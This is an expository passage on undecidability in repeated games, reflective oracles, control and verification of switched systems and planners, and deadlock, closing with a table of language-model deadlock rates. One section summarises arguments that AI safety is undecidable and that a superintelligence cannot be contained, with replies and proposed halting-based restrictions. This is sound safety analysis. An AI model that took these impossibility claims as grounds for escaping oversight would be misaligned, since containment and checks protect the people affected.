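The difficulty arises because a computable payoff may be a number that a program can only approximate more and more closely. A finite table of ordinary fractions causes no such trouble. Suppose one option pays 0 and the other pays 0 unless some program P stops. If P stops after t steps, the second option pays 2⁻ᵗ if P's output is "yes" and −2⁻ᵗ if it is "no". An algorithm that chose correctly in every such game would in effect forecast the output of every program that stops with "yes" or "no". But a program could then compute the forecast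 about itself and output the opposite, so no such algorithm exists.

Players restricted to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states, may need more computing power to choose a strategy than the model allows them for playing it. Nachbar and Zame note in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that every strategy an automaton can follow has a best response that some automaton can follow. A Turing machine can always find that best response, but there may be no automaton that can.

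### Learning by playing

A player who can't calculate what an opponent will do may be able to learn it over many rounds. Here, a strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each next move after every possible history of play. A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible strategies. The player revises these probabilities after each round and maximises expected payoff.

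Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game where everyone sees everyone's moves eventually predict each other well and play close to a Nash equilibrium, provided that their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Beliefs contain a grain of truth when each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others really use.

The requirement is stricter than it sounds because the opponent's actual strategy is a best response to the opponent's own prior. If both players consider the same set of strategies, that set must include best responses to beliefs about the set itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a small set that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until a given round or until anyone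 defects, and defects from then on. One of the strategies never defects first. If a player expects the other to defect in round 50, he does best to defect in round 49, and the set contains a strategy that does this.

The set of all strategies is too large for a prior to give each one positive probability. The set of all computable strategies is small enough, but it fails for the same reason that A failed against q. Suppose player 1 in repeated matching pennies gives every computable strategy some probability and cares only about the current round. If his best response to this belief were computable, player 2 could compute his move each round and show the other side, so she would never lose. But her strategy would also be computable, so he would learn to predict it and start winning, which is a contradiction. His best response is therefore not computable, and a player 2 who also considers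 only computable strategies would have left it out.

### Nachbar's theorem and Foster and Young's theorem

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that several natural requirements on such a set conflict. As Wyeth and colleagues present the theorem, it applies to infinitely repeated games that meet two conditions in each round. No player has an option that is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. And the most that a player can guarantee by committing to one option is less than the least an opponent can hold him to when he responds optimally. Matching pennies meets both conditions. In such a game, no set of strategies can have all of these properties:

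- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy in the set, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the set.
- **Purity:** for every randomising strategy in the set, there is a non-randomising one in the set that always picks a move to which the randomising strategy gives a probability above some fixed number ε.
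- **Consistency:** each player always has a response in the set that comes within ε of the best possible payoff.

The conflict arises in matching pennies, where player 1 scores 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. Suppose player 1 uses any strategy from the set. By purity, the set contains a non-randomising strategy that in each round picks a side he shows with probability above ε. By symmetry, it also contains the strategy that picks the opposite side each time. If player 2 uses this opposite strategy, the coins differ with probability above ε in every round, so player 1 averages less than 1 − ε. But player 2 isn't randomising, so once player 1 has learned to predict her, a best response would win every round. His strategy falls short of that by more than ε.

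Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) reached a similar conclusion from different premises:

- Each player chooses moves that exactly maximise expected payoff given his beliefs.
- Chance adds a small amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to the players' payoffs.

With probability one, the players then fail to learn to predict each other and do not approach a Nash equilibrium. A rational player randomises in matching pennies only if heads and tails look equally good, and the random amounts make the probability of an exact tie zero. So neither player randomises. If both could still predict each other, one of them would be knowingly choosing the losing side.

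### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way for agents to reason about each other without contradiction, by giving them a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. In computability theory, an oracle answers questions that a program could not answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where p is a fraction between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and query the same oracle.

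The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The last rule matters for a machine that asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the machine would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, where any answer is allowed. If the machine asks about 0.6 instead, the oracle answers yes with probability 0.4, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.6.

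The machine could try to get around this by first finding out its exact probability of outputting 1. It can get as close as it likes by asking about 0.49, 0.51, 0.499 and so on, but it can't determine from any series of questions that the probability is exactly one half. Without that information, it can't do the opposite of what the oracle implies.

An infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem related to Brouwer's guarantees that a reflective oracle exists. Random answers fill in the jump from yes to no, as randomising bar-goers did at El Farol. For some finite lists of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues can build an ordinary game whose equilibria give suitable answers. The game for the contrary machine's single question has three players.

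An agent can use the oracle to choose between two options, 0 and 1, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Let E be a machine that simulates once what would happen if the agent took each option, gets payoffs u₀ and u₁, and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. Averaged over possible simulation results, E outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when option 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and takes option 1 if the answer is yes.

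The simulated world may contain other agents of the same kind. This doesn't lead to an infinite regress, because each agent asks the oracle one question and acts on the answer. In matching pennies, suppose player 2 shows heads with probability 0.7. Heads is then better for player 1, so the oracle has to make him show heads every time. That would make tails better for player 2, so the oracle would have to make her show tails every time, which contradicts the 0.7. The only consistent answers make both players show heads with probability one half. The randomness in each player's choice between heads and tails comes from the oracle's answers rather than the player's own program.

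Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents built this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players would therefore choose the board game under one oracle and the hike under another. The oracle selects an equilibrium, but only because both players use the same oracle, much as they might rely on a shared convention.

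### Strategies with a grain of truth

The agents in that construction know what game they are in and which programs the others run. Wyeth and colleagues instead use reflective oracles for players who have to learn. They consider the set of all strategies that a coin-tossing machine with access to one particular reflective oracle can follow, which includes every computable strategy.

To form a prior, a player needs a list of the strategies in the set. Listing all machines isn't enough, because some of them run forever without choosing a move and no algorithm can identify all of these. The oracle solves this problem by giving definite odds even for a machine that never answers, so every machine on the list corresponds to a strategy. Wyeth and colleagues show that the set contains a strategy that can serve as a prior over the whole set, as well as best responses to that prior, so the set has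 a grain of truth.

Their first convergence result concerns infinitely repeated games with computable payoffs, in which players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. If all players are Bayesian and have this prior about the others, then for any ε above zero, their play eventually stays close to an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than ε by switching strategies, with probability one. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing heads about half the time.

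Another result covers players who don't know the game and may not know that other players exist. These players use Thompson sampling. They pick one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act optimally for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. In any computable game, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches one. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein had already proved this in a 2016 paper, but according to Wyeth and colleagues, that paper did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

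These results do not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the set fails one of Nachbar's conditions and the games fail one of Foster and Young's. The set fails Nachbar's purity condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what the t-th machine on the list would do and then does the opposite. Every non-randomising strategy in the set is on the list, so in some round this strategy is certain to make a different move. The games fail Foster and Young's condition because the set of games is countable, so the payoffs can't be randomly perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also assign odds to machines that never answer so that heads and tails have exactly equal value.

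The reply to Nachbar seems more satisfying than the reply to Foster and Young, because giving up purity has no obvious drawback, whereas exact ties depend on an oracle that suits the game's exact payoffs. All players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

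### Answers that settle without a signal

No program can do everything a reflective oracle does, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to the right value. The program doesn't have to indicate how close the current guess is.

The halting problem is a simple example. To guess whether a program stops, one can start with "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, and from some point on it is correct. But while the guess is still "no", the procedure gives no indication of whether it will change. This is much weaker than ordinary approximation, where a program computing π, for example, can guarantee the first hundred digits.

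The strategies in the 2024 results are limit-computable in this sense, and Wyeth and colleagues say that programs can approximate their solution arbitrarily closely. But an agent with a deadline has difficulty knowing when the approximation is good enough. Suppose an agent has to show a coin at noon, and its current guess is that the strategy shows heads with probability 0.9. If it acts on that guess, an opponent who knows the guess can win nine times out of ten, even though later guesses might settle at 0.5. With another hour, the agent's guess might be better, the same or temporarily worse.

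The theorems require the guesses about what the strategy recommends to settle before each move, and the players need enough rounds to learn about each other. An agent that acts before its guesses settle is using a different strategy, so the theorems do not guarantee that it will learn. Agents that stop calculating at different points may also rely on different approximations of the oracle, which undermines the assumption that they share an oracle.

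### Agents that also predict themselves

In most of this work, a player has beliefs about others but treats its own choice as separate. Wyeth and colleagues also consider a player who is unsure what it will do later. This player predicts its own future moves the same way it predicts everything else, and picks the current move that looks best given those predictions. They prove that, with a suitable reflective oracle, such a player can exist without its predictions ruling out the strategy it actually follows.

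Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a general theory around this idea. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and predict their own actions along with everything they observe. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will choose. If two copies of such an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, each can expect its copy to do whatever it does. With the payoffs used earlier, each then expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist would object, as in Death in Damascus, that one player's choice does not change the other's.

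Nash equilibrium is the wrong standard for such agents, since in this game it requires both to defect. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. They prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, and they use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition. The priors of these agents cover every computable universe and favour simple ones. A universe with similar agents takes less information to describe than one with dissimilar agents, so these agents expect some similarity from the start.

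An agent in a subjective equilibrium may still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities, but the convergence result applies to subjective equilibria. Their construction uses reflective oracles, so it has the same problem of knowing when an approximation is good enough to act on.

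### Settling for good performance

The bounded agents that Oesterheld and colleagues describe only have to do well compared with the hypotheses that do not overestimate the agent's reward. A hypothesis can therefore be useful without describing the opponent correctly, and the agents need neither an oracle nor a prior that includes the opponent's real strategy.

One way to build the agent is to hold an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has accumulated. The highest bidder chooses the agent's option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which adds up without limit, so one that has lost its wealth can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the agent does not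 overestimate its rewards on average.

This agent can finish its calculation in every round. It needs more computing time than its hypotheses, but only by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that some extra time is generally necessary. If the agent used no more time than its hypotheses, one of them could run the agent's own program, recommend an option the agent was not about to take, and predict the highest possible reward for it. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it, which would violate the criterion.

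The same approach works for facts that are merely too hard to compute. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to a distant binary digit of π. A perfect reasoner would calculate the digit. If the agent can't predict such digits better than chance, it learns to value them at one half and takes the 0.6 almost every time.

The criterion is less demanding when two such agents play each other. In the long run, it guarantees each agent at least the average payoff it could secure by committing to one option. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than this minimum, some pair of agents that meet the criterion ends up arbitrarily close to that pattern. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimum is 1, so two agents can learn to cooperate and get 2 each, even though each cares only about the current round.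 In matching pennies, the minimum is 0, because the opponent can beat any fixed side. The theorem therefore allows a pair in which player 1 wins about 99 rounds in every 100, although player 2 could average one half against any opponent by tossing a fair coin that the opponent can't predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require an agent to randomise. Their criterion sets no standard for how well the agent does in any particular round, so an agent that meets it may still bet badly on the first thousand digits of π. They argue that no theory could tell an agent how to make the best use of, say, ten hours of computing on any problem it might face, so they ask only that it learn to do well when problems keep coming.

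## Undecidable questions in control and verification

An engineer who builds a controller has to find out beforehand whether it will work as intended. For several ordinary classes of system, no algorithm answers this question in every case, even if the engineer knows the controller's rule exactly and every fact about the system it acts on.

### Systems that switch between modes

A switched linear system has a state, which is a list of numbers, and a finite set of modes. At each step, the current mode multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, and something outside the engineer's control picks the next mode. Suppose the state is a pair (a, b), mode 1 turns it into (2b, 0), and mode 2 turns it into (0, 2a). Repeating either mode brings every state to (0, 0) in two steps. But mode 2 followed by mode 1 turns (a, b) into (4a, 0), so alternating the modes makes the state grow fourfold every two steps.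 The engineer therefore has to consider every possible order of modes.

The joint spectral radius is the largest long-run growth factor per step that any order of modes can produce, which is 2 in this example. If it is below 1, every state shrinks to zero, and if it is above 1, some order makes the state grow without limit. *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) proves that two problems are undecidable for finite sets of matrices with rational entries, even sets of only two: determining whether the radius is at most 1, and determining whether all products of the matrices stay bounded.

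The proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, which have finitely many states, read a string of symbols, and move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. The emptiness problem asks whether any string leaves the automaton in an accepting state with probability above some threshold. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, presents three proofs that no algorithm solves this problem. In the proof by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton, the string is a supposed record of a simple computer's run, and the automaton uses random choices to test it. A string that passes with high probability exists only if the computer halts. Rote shows that the problem remains undecidable for one fixed automaton with 11 states, where only the probabilities of starting in each state vary.

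Treating probabilities as amounts of water in tanks, one for each state, turns an automaton into a switched system. Each symbol becomes a mode that moves water between tanks in the given proportions. A reset mode discards the water in the non-accepting tanks, divides the rest by the threshold, and returns it to the starting tanks. If the threshold is 0.5 and some string is accepted with probability 0.6, running that string and then resetting turns one litre into 1.2 litres. Repeating this makes the amount grow without limit, passing six litres after ten rounds. If no string exceeds the threshold, no cycle gains water, so the amounts stay bounded. An algorithm for deciding boundedness would therefore solve the emptiness problem. A standard construction combines all the modes into two larger matrices.

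Whether all trajectories stay bounded is undecidable even when the system is deterministic and picks its own mode. Blondel and Tsitsiklis also consider a system that uses one matrix when a certain combination of the numbers in its state is negative and another matrix otherwise. They construct such systems so that a suitable starting state can produce any sequence of modes.

A program can compute upper and lower bounds that converge to the joint spectral radius. The bounds eventually show whether the radius is above or below 1, unless it is exactly 1, in which case the program can run forever. An engineer who wants a safety margin would reject such a system anyway, but can't tell how long to wait for the program to finish. No computable function of the matrices gives a length of mode sequence that is sure to reveal an unstable system, because checking every sequence up to that length would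 answer the undecidable question.

Blondel and Tsitsiklis left open whether an algorithm can determine if the radius is strictly below 1, which holds exactly when every state shrinks to zero. Testing every repeating pattern of modes would not be enough, because Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov prove in *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable* that some pair of 2 × 2 matrices shrinks the state to zero under every repeating pattern but not under some non-repeating sequence.

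### Planning without seeing the state

The emptiness problem for probabilistic automata is a planning problem in which the string is a plan, its symbols are actions, and the accepting states are the goal. The planner knows the odds of each action's effects but never sees what happened. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, used this correspondence to show that no algorithm can determine, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold.

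They extended the result to partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent receives some information about the state as it acts. The later journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, identifies two conditions that together lead to undecidability: the agent acts over an infinite or indefinite period, and it has only probabilistic information about the state.

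A safety margin does not help here as it did with the matrices. Rote describes automata for which either some string succeeds with probability above 1 − ε or every string succeeds with probability below ε, where ε can be as small as we like. No algorithm can always determine which is true. So a planner has no general method even for distinguishing a 99 per cent chance of success from a 1 per cent chance.

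Discounting future rewards makes it possible to approximate the best value a planner can achieve. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and shrinks by 10 per cent with every step of delay, everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003 to the total. A planner can ignore those later steps and search only the first 100. But it is still undecidable whether the best value exceeds an exact threshold.

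### Plans that change what agents know

Some planning problems have goals about what agents know, such as getting a message to Bob without Carol finding out. Epistemic planning represents such a situation as a set of possible worlds, with links showing which worlds each agent considers possible. An action can change these links, and agents may be unsure which action took place. The task is to find a sequence of actions that achieves the goal.

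Achilleos (2026) shows in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* that no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists, even under two strong restrictions. Actions can change beliefs but no other facts, and the condition for an action can refer to what an agent knows but not to what one agent knows about another's knowledge. Earlier proofs needed either conditions with one more level of nested knowledge or actions that changed facts.

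The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which starts with a finite set of blocks, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another on the bottom. The problem is to find a sequence of blocks, with repeats allowed, whose top and bottom strings read the same. For example, if one block has 0 over 01 and another has 10 over 0, placing them in that order gives 010 on both lines. No algorithm can determine for every set of blocks whether such a sequence exists.

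Achilleos turns each set of blocks into a two-stage planning problem. In the first stage, each action adds a block by lengthening two chains of possible worlds, one for the top string and one for the bottom. In the second stage, each action removes the last symbol from both chains if the two symbols agree. The plan succeeds if it removes every symbol, which is possible only if the blocks match. A longer chain represents more levels of belief about belief, so the beliefs serve as an unlimited memory.

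The problem is undecidable for two or more agents under all the usual assumptions about knowledge. It is decidable for a single agent who always knows what it does not know, and for any number of agents if the conditions and effects of actions concern only plain facts rather than what agents know. Under that second restriction, a plan can't include an instruction such as "tell Carol only if Bob already knows".

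### Populations and learners

An engineer may also want to know how a group of agents will behave. Grim (1997), in *The Undecidability of the Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a grid in which each cell plays an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with its eight neighbours. Each cell then adopts the strategy of its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour outscored it.

Grim ran this on a 64 × 64 grid with eight simple strategies. In one run, tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, had taken over the grid by the 22nd generation. Another run began with the same proportions of each strategy arranged differently, and two strategies that mostly defect soon settled into a lasting equilibrium. The outcome therefore depends on where the strategies start as well as how common they are.

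No algorithm can predict, for every finite patch of strategies on an infinite grid, whether one strategy will keep spreading until it dominates any area we choose. Grim's proof uses six strategies, which identify each other by their first three moves. Four of them behave like wires, the two ends of an electric pulse, and empty background, so they can form logic gates and computers. The other two make a "strategy bomb", a small block of a highly invasive strategy inside a protective border. When a pulse along a wire breaks the border, the invader spreads without limit. As in the halting proof, if a prediction algorithm existed, a patch could run it on its own description and make the prediction wrong, by setting off the bomb only if the algorithm predicted that no strategy would take over.

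Grim limits the conclusion to idealised infinite models and does not think it makes the Prisoner's Dilemma useless as a model. If we ignore random tie-breaks, a program can follow the arrangements on a finite grid until one repeats. But a 64 × 64 grid with eight strategies has about 10³⁶⁹⁹ arrangements, so the guarantee that this search ends has little practical value.

Undecidable questions also arise when agents learn. Under replicator dynamics, the share of each strategy grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its payoff is above or below the average. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, prove that for some payoff table this process can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. They take a known smooth flow in 18-dimensional space that simulates a universal computer and embed it in the dynamics of a game. Play enters a certain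 region exactly when the simulated computer halts with a certain output, so no algorithm can determine for every starting point whether play will enter a given region.

Andrade and colleagues conclude that convergence to equilibrium is also undecidable in general, because it is a special case of reaching a region. Their conclusion needs a further argument, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. The regions in their proof represent the outputs of computations, and they don't show that these regions can be equilibria.

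Their game is also far from anything people play. They bound its size at about 10¹⁷ options per player, though they think this bound is loose. They note that specific games may avoid the problem, and their proof requires continuous time. For multiplicative weights, the step-by-step version that computers run, they show only that it can simulate computations up to any length fixed in advance. Whether it can simulate every computation is an open question.

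### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it has such a property.

Suppose we want to check that a program never issues a dangerous command. Given any program M and an input, we can write a new program that simulates M on that input without carrying out its commands, then issues a dangerous command if M halts. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever on that input, so a checker that correctly classified every program as safe or unsafe would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

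*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of argument to show that no algorithm can determine for every AI system whether it would harm people. It concludes that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, replies that the argument does not rule out practical work on making AI systems safe.

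Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must handle every program, but an engineer may have only one controller to verify, and the proof that it is safe may be short. Suppose each mode of a switched system rotates the state and shrinks it by 10 per cent. The state then stays bounded whatever order the modes run in, and falls below 1 per cent of its original size in 44 steps. This one-line argument verifies the system, even though boundedness is undecidable for the class it belongs to.

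A more careful version of the pessimistic argument is that any sound set of axioms leaves infinitely many cases of an undecidable problem unsettled, so some safe controllers cannot be proved safe from those axioms. An engineer who designs the controller can avoid these cases, but one who receives it from someone else, or from a training process that did not aim at provability, has less freedom to do so. Even then, undecidability is probably not the main obstacle. A neural network with fixed layers and fixed-size inputs has only finitely many cases, but far too many to check them all.

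### Building from parts that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and propose restricting what engineers build. They start from a finite set of components and ways of combining them, all proved to preserve a desired property. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

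They emphasise that the system must always halt. An ordinary neural network does, because it has a finite number of layers and each does a fixed amount of arithmetic. They also assume a judge, a program that accepts or rejects each output given its input. If inputs are L bits long, an engineer can check whether the judge accepts every output by running the network on all 2ᴸ inputs. For 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, this would take some 40 trillion years at a billion inputs per second.

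A less demanding method is to run the judge on each output as the system produces it and replace any rejected output with one that the judge accepts. The resulting system always satisfies the judge, but it runs more slowly and may be less useful. The method also requires a good judge, and Melo and colleagues regard writing one as the main practical difficulty.

Repetition can undo these guarantees. A language model that stops after a fixed number of words may still be part of an agent that calls it endlessly. Similarly, a judge that examines one output at a time has not approved the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They would keep the number of final states small, perhaps 32, so that human specialists could examine each one. They give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, which seems generous,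 since an agent taking a billion steps per second would need about 38 million years to reach it.

The 2025 journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. But a system can do something harmful before it halts, and the 2024 version acknowledges that a system that halts may not be aligned, meaning that it may not do what its designers intended.

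Alignment is undecidable even for programs that always halt, unless their inputs are also limited. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program M for n steps, and issues a harmful command if M has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it is harmless on every input only if M never stops, so checking that it is harmless would require solving the halting problem. Melo and colleagues' claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable therefore depends on their assumption of fixed-size inputs.

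### What an engineer can give up

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI system infallibly, completely and tractably all at once. An infallible checker never approves an unsafe system, and a complete one approves every safe system. For finite hardware, the argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine for every logical formula whether it holds in some finite structure. This limits a checker that has to cover hardware of every finite size, but a single machine of known size has only finitely many states. The claim also doesn't rule out checkers that meet only some of the three requirements.

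The engineer can limit the question to a finite period. With five actions and ten steps, there are 9,765,625 fixed sequences of actions, and a program can calculate the success probability of each. Goldsmith et al. (1997), in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, show that testing and finding small plans is decidable, although many versions are probably too hard to solve efficiently in general. The engineer also learns nothing about what happens after that period. If a controller's error grows by 0.1 per cent per step, it less than triples in 1,000 steps but grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000.

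Limiting the wrong quantity can leave a question undecidable. Bell, Halava and Hirvensalo (2010), in *On the Joint Spectral Radius for Bounded Matrix Languages*, studied switched systems with a fixed maximum number of switches but no limit on the time between them. For these systems, an algorithm can determine whether every starting state converges to zero, but no algorithm can determine whether every starting state stays bounded.

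Another option is to restrict the class of systems or ask a less detailed question. Blondel and Tsitsiklis note that boundedness is decidable for matrices with whole-number entries, but such matrices can't represent a mode that shrinks the state by 10 per cent. For planning, *Complexity of Conditional Planning* replaces expected reward with goals such as never leaving a set of desired states. The planner needs to track only which states are possible, not how likely each one is. Ten states have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so the search is finite. But the planner would reject a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the desired states, even if every alternative were much worse in other ways.

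The engineer can also keep the original question and use a checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove safe. For switched systems, the usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of the state that decreases at every step in every mode. If one exists, the system is stable. The simplest kind is a single quadratic formula for all modes, which a computer can search for efficiently. But some stable systems have no such formula, as Ahmadi and Jungers (2015) point out in *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems*.

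More complicated Lyapunov functions work for more systems. Every stable switched system has a polynomial Lyapunov function of some degree, but Ahmadi and Jungers prove that no fixed degree is enough for all of them, even for pairs of 2 × 2 matrices. In their numerical experiment, the required degree rose to 24 before they stopped. They also use the undecidability result to show that no computable function of the matrix entries gives a sufficient degree. A checker that stops at a fixed degree therefore rejects some stable systems, while a checker that keeps trying higher degrees never finishes on an unstable system.

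Engineers still work within these limits. *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* (2026) notes that most methods compute tractable bounds on the joint spectral radius instead of its exact value. When such a method fails to certify a controller, the engineer doesn't know whether the controller is unstable or stable but hard to certify. The engineer can allow more complicated certificates or redesign the controller so that a simple one works, though the redesign may reduce performance.

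## Deadlock between agents that wait for each other

Two controllers that are each provably safe can still leave their machines stuck facing each other. Suppose each car on the one-lane street is programmed to wait until the other has moved. Each program finishes its calculation, but the result is to wait, so neither car moves. This is a deadlock, a state in which no agent acts because each is waiting for another to act first.

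In a livelock, the agents keep acting but make no progress because their actions cancel out. For example, two people meet in a corridor and repeatedly step to the same side. Plain indecision needs only one agent. A driver who stops at a junction because he can't choose between two routes isn't waiting for anyone else to move.

A short program can detect an existing deadlock in any finite group of agents, so none of these deadlocks is a case of logical undecidability. The program goes from each agent to the one it is waiting for, and if this chain leads back to the start, the agents in it are deadlocked. Predicting a deadlock is harder and can run into the halting problem, since two agents might wait for each other only if some program they both simulate halts.

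### The dining philosophers

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised the standard example of deadlock in 1965. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. They all follow the same program: pick up the left fork, wait for the right one, eat, and put both down. This works if they get hungry at different times. If they all pick up their left forks at the same moment, each waits for a fork that his neighbour will put down only after eating.

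In 1971 Edward Coffman, Michael Elphick and Arie Shoshani identified four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock over resources:

- **Mutual exclusion:** only one agent at a time can use a resource.
- **Hold and wait:** an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- **No pre-emption:** nobody can take a resource away from the agent that holds it.
- **Circular wait:** in some closed chain of agents, each waits for something that the next one holds.

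A designer therefore has to remove only one of these conditions to prevent deadlock. Enough extra forks would remove the first. A rule that philosophers must pick up both forks together or neither would remove the second, and a waiter who could take a fork back would remove the third.

We can prevent a circular wait by numbering the forks from 1 to 5 around the table and telling each philosopher to pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. A philosopher who holds one fork then always waits for one with a higher number. In a circular wait, the numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and still return to where they started, which is impossible. The drawback is that the philosopher between forks 5 and 1 may have to wait for fork 1 while fork 5 lies unused.

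### Identical philosophers

Numbering the forks makes one philosopher reach first for the fork on the opposite side from everyone else. In 1981, Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin studied the case where nothing distinguishes the philosophers. The philosophers all run the same program, the forks have no numbers, there is no waiter, and neighbours can affect each other only through what they share. Lehmann and Rabin proved that under these conditions no deterministic program can guarantee that anyone eats.

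Suppose all five start in the same state and take one step each, in order around the table. If the first philosopher picks up his left fork, each of the others does the same in turn, because he is in the same state and his own left fork is free too. After each round, all five are again in the same state. If one were eating, they would all be eating, but neighbours can't eat at the same time, so nobody ever eats.

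A cleverer deterministic program doesn't help. If the philosophers put their forks down after waiting for a minute, they all do so together, and the deadlock becomes a livelock. Real philosophers would seldom stay in step, but a guarantee has to cover the case where they do.

Lehmann and Rabin's solution uses coin tosses to make identical agents behave differently, which is called symmetry breaking. A hungry philosopher tosses a coin to choose a side, waits until that fork is free and picks it up. If the other fork is also free, he takes it and eats. Otherwise he puts the first fork down and tosses again. As long as everyone keeps getting turns, in any order, somebody eventually eats with probability one. A second version of the program ensures, also with probability one, that every hungry philosopher eventually eats.

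This does not guarantee that anyone will eat by a particular time. Suppose, for simplicity, that the philosophers act in step and start each round with no forks. Somebody then eats unless all five coins agree, which has a probability of 1/16. The chance that nobody has eaten after five rounds is just under one in a million, and it keeps shrinking with more rounds but never reaches zero.

Coin tosses are safer for the philosophers at the table than for cars on the one-lane street, because a failed toss only delays the philosophers a little, while two cars that both go will collide. The cars would do better to wait for random lengths of time and then move slowly enough to stop again.

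### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested large language models on the philosophers' problem. Each trial used several copies of one model, usually five. At each step a copy could reach for its left or right fork, release what it held, or wait. It could see the state of its two forks and how often it had eaten. A copy that got both forks ate and put them down automatically. A trial lasted at most 30 steps.

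The models were five that companies released in 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tested agents that moved at random. These are the results for five agents without communication, from 20 or 30 trials each:

| Agent | Deadlock, all acting at once | Deadlock, one acting at a time | Group meals per step, all acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.446 |
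| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.146 |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% | 0.303 |

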